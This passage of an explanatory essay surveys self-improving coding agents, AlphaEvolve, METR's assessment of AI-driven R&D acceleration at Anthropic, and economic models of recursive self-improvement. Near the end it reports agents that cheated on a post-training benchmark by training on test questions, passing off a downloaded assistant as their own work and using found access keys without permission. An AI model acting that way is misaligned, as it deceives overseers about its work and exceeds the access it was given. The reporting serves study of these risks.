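| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The saving in time is more convincing than the difference in scores. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM's agent solved 34 and the DGM's solved 32, a difference that could easily be chance. But part of the time saving came from running tests and creating versions in parallel, not from choosing better parents.

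### Changing how the changes are made

In the DGM, the agent can't edit the human-written step that examines past attempts and selects what the agent should improve. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

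This freedom brought no clear advantage on coding. The new system, DGM-H, improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the DGM improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. DGM-H began with a more general step than the DGM's fixed one, which already suited programming.

The difference was larger on other tasks. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. DGM-H improved from 0% to 71%, while a version in which the original meta agent made every change stayed at 0%. The starting agent scored 0% because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would be right half the time, so much of the apparent improvement came from fixing the format. A DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and the difference from DGM-H was not statistically significant.

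The meta agent also changed how it worked. It added a program to record scores across versions, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one memory entry, it noted that a version had begun accepting 94% of papers and that an earlier correction had gone too far. In its next change, it set clearer reasons for rejecting a paper.

### Did later rounds improve faster?

A rising benchmark score can't settle this, because agents tend to solve the easiest tasks first and no score can exceed 100%. A better test would be to take improvers from early and late in a run, give each the same starting agent and the same number of attempts, and compare the gains.

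Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did something close to this with a measure called improvement@k, the gain from a starting task agent to the best of k new ones. They kept the meta agent fixed during the test, so that it measured existing skill at improving agents. The new task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. These are the median gains, in percentage points, after 50 attempts:

| What the test used from earlier runs on other tasks | Gain |
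|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 10 |
| The meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The gain came almost entirely from the improved meta agent, which is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements. The same test produced no gain with agents from the DGM, including those from its hand-adapted version trained on other tasks. But here too the starting agent scored 0% because of its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to find and fix such faults would gain a great deal from that alone.

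The advantage seems to have been mainly a head start. In a longer test, the meta agent could keep rewriting itself for 200 rounds. Systems that started with an agent from earlier runs reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fixed meta agent had already reached 63% after 50 attempts, so the extra rounds and continued self-rewriting added very little.

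The DGM comparison supports a similar conclusion about coding. Progress lasted longer when improved agents wrote the changes, but each round didn't necessarily bring a larger gain than the one before. None of these experiments measured improvers at enough stages to show acceleration, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish it.

### The same model, used better

Replacing the model while keeping the scaffold separates the contribution of each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with the best agent from the DGM's run on SWE-bench, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

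| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original scaffold, but 9.5 points better with the improved scaffold. The original scaffold had hidden the difference between the models, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model can't do better. But the improved scaffold helped o3-mini much less, so its value also depends on the model.

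Gains also carried over between benchmarks, but unevenly. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution in a single file, so an agent developed on them may have little need for tools to navigate a large project.

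HGM's longest run was a stricter test with newer models. After 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score with GPT-5 mini had risen from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related collection that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so most of the improvement carried over. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level design because SWE-agent, a leading scaffold made by people, solved 39.6% of those 207 tasks with the same model, one task fewer than HGM's agent.

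These gains are improvements to the scaffold, not the model, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on them. If the model, the projects and the feedback stay fixed, a single unchanging program could simulate the whole search, including every edit. Self-editing may find a good way to use these resources much sooner, but it can't solve a task that no program with the same resources could solve in principle.

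According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, rather than in a separate search beforehand. The DGM's creators suggest that future agents could also rewrite the programs that train their models, but they left that expensive step for later work.

### What the score leaves out

A benchmark can select only for what it measures, so a change might raise the score while introducing a security hole or making the agent's code too tangled for people to review. The DGM's creators ran agents in sandboxes, monitored their changes and reported no harmful behaviour. But an unsafe agent would have scored lower only if it also solved fewer tasks.

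The tasks used for selection also work as training data, even though nobody trains the model. When the DGM proposes a feature after an attempt at a SWE-bench task, its prompt includes the official tests and their results, along with an instruction to propose improvements that would help with any project. The agent can't see these tests while attempting the task, but the resulting scaffold may still suit the benchmark better than other work, so results on tasks not used for selection are more informative. Faulty tests, which OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified, could also lead the search to discard good changes.

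In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agent couldn't edit the evaluator or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers also kept the final test tasks hidden. These precautions make it harder to cheat by changing the score directly, but an agent could still exploit a weakness in the tasks used for selection. Because the agent can't correct the evaluator, people have to notice when the benchmark rewards the wrong thing.

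## Is AI-written code speeding up the development of AI?

A coding agent that rewrites its scaffold still runs on the same model. To get a better model, someone has to think of a change to the training, write the code for it, test it in experiments, and run the training on many chips. People at AI companies already do this work with help from their current models, so a model that programs better may speed up the development of its successor.

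The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it can overstate how much AI helps, since a team can produce more code without learning anything new. Research output, the number of useful findings a team makes, is a better measure but much harder to count. The most relevant measure for self-improvement is how fast the models' capabilities grow. A company could have AI write all of its code without speeding up that growth if its researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips.

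### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has closed the loop on a small scale. A programmer gives it instructions, a first version of some program and an evaluator that scores new versions, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. The system then repeats three steps:

1. It draws earlier versions from a database and puts them into prompts.
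2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. A computer compiles and scores the results, and the best correct versions go into the database.

The system also keeps a variety of programs, for example ones of different lengths, so that near-copies of the best program so far don't replace all the others.

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has been used to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and improve kernels for matrix multiplication. A kernel is a short program that performs one basic operation on a chip, and training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one such kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini wrote code that sped up its own training.

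Checking was easy because a computer can time a kernel and compare its output with the old kernel's. The overall gain was small because the kernel was a small part of training. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the two figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of Gemini's training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If training needs two processes that each take half of the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computation falls by 45%. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would raise the saving only to 49.5%, because the other process still needs as much computation as before. The economists call the result a growth spurt, a burst of progress that stalls unless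 AI starts to speed up the other process too.

They expect AI to help most with work that takes little compute to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with work that takes a lot, such as designing new model architectures. A new architecture may do well in a small trial but disappoint in a full training run, so the only reliable check can take as much compute as the full run.

Anthropic tests each new model internally by having it try to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. The models improved by a large amount, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains them 52 times as fast. The score depends on how slow the code was at the start, and engineers have presumably worked hard on the code that the company actually uses. If a kernel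 already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

### From more code to more research

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. The company said that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware noted that all these figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic had filed to go public days before publishing them.

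Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for research. If each line was as good and as wordy as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He added that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

To see how such a calculation goes, suppose that research output is proportional to

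code^a × (other work)^(1 − a).

If a is 1/3 and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If a is 1/10, output rises by only 23%. So the increase depends on how much research relies on code, which nobody has measured well. It also depends on the assumption about quality, because if models write longer programs than people do for the same job, eight times as many lines contain less than eight times as much work.

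Some evidence suggests that the quality assumption fails. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers in March 2026 looked at fixes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and found that the projects' maintainers would have refused to merge about half of them. Since passing these outside checks isn't enough, somebody also has to read the code, and writing code faster doesn't speed that up. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much.

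Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer eases this bottleneck, but the company's research now depends partly on Claude to check its own work, and Claude misses many hard bugs.

Surveys don't settle the question either. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI tools made respondents three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are this large. In its earlier experiment, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

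### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Evidence on how fast capabilities are improving comes mainly from one investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

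They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the training had become, figures on staff and computing power, counts of code, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so they judged records rather than testing the models.

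Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

This judgement is based partly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

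The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in the models' scores and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more believable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is obvious, but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The three later models don't fit that account well. They also explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower than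 METR's. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that the amount of computation used for training hadn't started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, with a subjective estimate of about 80%.

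Taken literally, this means if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. The 80% figure is less reliable than the 1.9 because it didn't come from a statistical procedure, Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence behind it.

The interviews do suggest how AI could have this effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. Faster coding here leads directly to more research, at least until the experiments have to wait for chips. AI mostly helped people in this way and seldom contributed on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

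Staff put the effect on their own work much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were right, a researcher who does desk work 12 times as fast may still wait as long as before for a training run to finish.

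### What Anthropic withheld, and what it said before

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. They did, and METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

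Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the decision made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

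Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In August, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, Mowshowitz recalls.

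A reader of the public August report could easily have taken "not yet 2" to mean something like 1.3. METR said that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's assessment of its own acceleration is also a self-check, and METR's outside check gave a different answer.

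The result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power usually prevent one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### Faster at what?

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. Benchmarks consist of such tasks because their answers have to be scored. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index focuses on verifiable tasks and partly because Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025. But it also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

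Training methods are likely to improve models more at benchmark tasks than at deciding which experiment to run next. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on problems that a computer can check, which are the kind that benchmarks contain, so as a company gets better at it, its models should improve fastest on those problems. A good choice of experiment is harder to specify, for much the same reason that most software has no complete specification, and a higher benchmark score doesn't show that a model has got better at choosing experiments.

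But AI could accelerate its own development even if it sped up only checkable tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. This feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. If making algorithms more efficient is mostly a checkable task, models could keep getting better at it while improving much more slowly at everything else. How far the loop would go depends on how much of AI research is easy to check, like speeding up a kernel, rather than hard to check, like choosing an architecture.

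### Can agents train a model without help?

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on one part of AI research, post-training, from start to finish. Post-training turns a raw model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small raw model, a target benchmark, a way to measure the score, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It has to find data, choose a method and run the training itself.

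In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the official assistants that companies had made from the same kind of raw models averaged 51.1%. The companies' teams had no ten-hour limit, and they were building general assistants rather than aiming at one benchmark at a time. The comparison therefore shows how far the agents' models fell short of good ones, but not how the agents compare with people who have ten hours and one chip.

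By November the gap had narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on seven benchmarks. These are the overall averages and four of the individual scores, in percent:

| Who did the post-training | Average | Tool use | School mathematics | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the raw model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 34.5 | 7.8 |
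| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 58.9 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| The company's own team | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 70.1 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the raw model and the official assistant. The 23.2% from March is an average over a different set of raw models, so the rise to 36.5% overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount.

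GPT-5.6 Sol even beat the company's team at tool use, where a program can check whether the model made the right call. Relative to the team, it did worst on open-ended requests, where another language model judges the answers. Both results fit the idea that agents do best where checking is easy. Claude Opus 4.8 is an exception, because it did much better on open-ended requests than on coding, compared with the team. On a benchmark of health questions, which the table leaves out, two of the agents beat the official assistant.

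The coding column bears most directly on self-improvement, and no agent matched the team in it. If an agent could already post-train a small model so that it writes better code than the same model post-trained by experts, that would be a strong sign that the self-improvement loop works without people.

Some agents in the March study cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished assistant and presenting it as their own work, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission. Someone who saw only the final score would have counted these as successes. If a company let agents improve its models and kept whatever scored highest, it would need to catch every such trick.

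Other researchers have since raised scores by improving the scaffold, giving agents separate stages for planning, data, training and evaluation, or a shared memory of what earlier attempts found. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) builds a large supply of post-training tasks that a computer can run, so that a model can learn from recorded attempts at training models and keep the skill in its own weights.

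All of this concerns work with a set goal. The agents were not asked to decide whether the benchmark was worth improving or which new method to invent, and forecasts of when AI will take over those decisions differ by years. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February, Kwa described a simple model in which AI research reaches 99% automation around 2032. Todd used newer data, but he also assumed that a steep recent trend would continue through the tasks that are hardest to specify.

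### When faster research keeps getting faster

Even if AI did all the research, whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Software efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of training compute. One measure of it is the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues report that this time has fallen by a factor of 700 since 2019, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. Suppose each doubling of research effort yields r doublings of efficiency over time. To keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace, research effort must then rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling of efficiency.

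Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient allows the same chips to do twice as much of it. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as much work gets done per month. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, this factor is 0.89. When the first doubling takes a year, the second takes less than 11 months, and an endless series of doublings would take about nine years in total. Some physical or practical limit would end the series first, but progress would keep accelerating until then. If r is 1, the pace stays the same. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35, and the tenth doubling takes more than 14 times as long as the first. Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines must lead to an intelligence explosion overlooked the need for r to exceed 1, as Cunningham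 and colleagues observe.

Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth for the first phase of training alone range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to threefold, and one estimate for the whole training process is tenfold. If research effort has grown as fast as the supply of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, r is 0.3 with the lowest estimate (log 1.5 / log 3.3) and 1.9 with the highest. Staff numbers have grown somewhat more slowly, at two to three times a year, and using them to measure research effort would raise both values.

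While people still do much of the research, r alone doesn't decide the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by two other numbers:

r × (extra research effort from 1% more capability, in %) × (extra capability from 1% more efficiency, in %) > 1.

They call acceleration above this threshold self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if the company added no people or chips. Suppose r is 1.2, but a 1% gain in software efficiency improves models only enough to increase research effort by 0.5%. The product is 0.6, so progress would slow down without further hiring and more computing power.

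Any of these numbers can fall if some input runs short, and computing power for experiments is an obvious candidate. According to an estimate that the economists cite, OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. If a model writes the code for ten times as many experiments, the lab still needs the chips to run them. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips have been inconclusive.

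Better models bring in revenue that can relieve that shortage by paying for more chips, though this feedback loop is slower. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. This loop could speed up AI progress even if model-written code didn't help research at all.

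### Is the threshold near?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the acceleration would sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic modelled its own index. They calculated that it would if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Because the gains compound, a ten-point rise would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with about 4 at 15%.

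By this estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain itself. The economists added that the 9% seemed to be rising, and two of them, writing for METR, called the calculation very loose and a first draft. Its main weakness is that it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, the kind of evidence that METR discounted in Anthropic's case.

The November assessment is better evidence because it looks at how fast the models improved rather than how productive people felt. At least for Anthropic and for well-specified tasks, it makes it hard to defend the sceptical view of a year ago that AI-written code had no visible effect on the pace of progress. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further gains in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the result.

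The pace of progress can double even when the self-improvement loop is below the threshold. If AI doubled a company's research effort once and then helped no further, progress would speed up at first, but it would slow back towards its old pace because each later doubling of efficiency would take more work than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. Above the threshold of 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of models, and below it the effects die away. Progress can be rapid below 1, and a company can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

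Anthropic's other inputs also grew: the company kept hiring, and its training compute kept increasing, though METR found that it grew no faster than before. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from these inputs and find that it is large enough to keep the pace rising on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the data they think would help most: how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic showed METR records of its efficiency, its staff and its spending on AI agents. But the public version of the assessment leaves out most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outside economists can't yet put those numbers into the formula.
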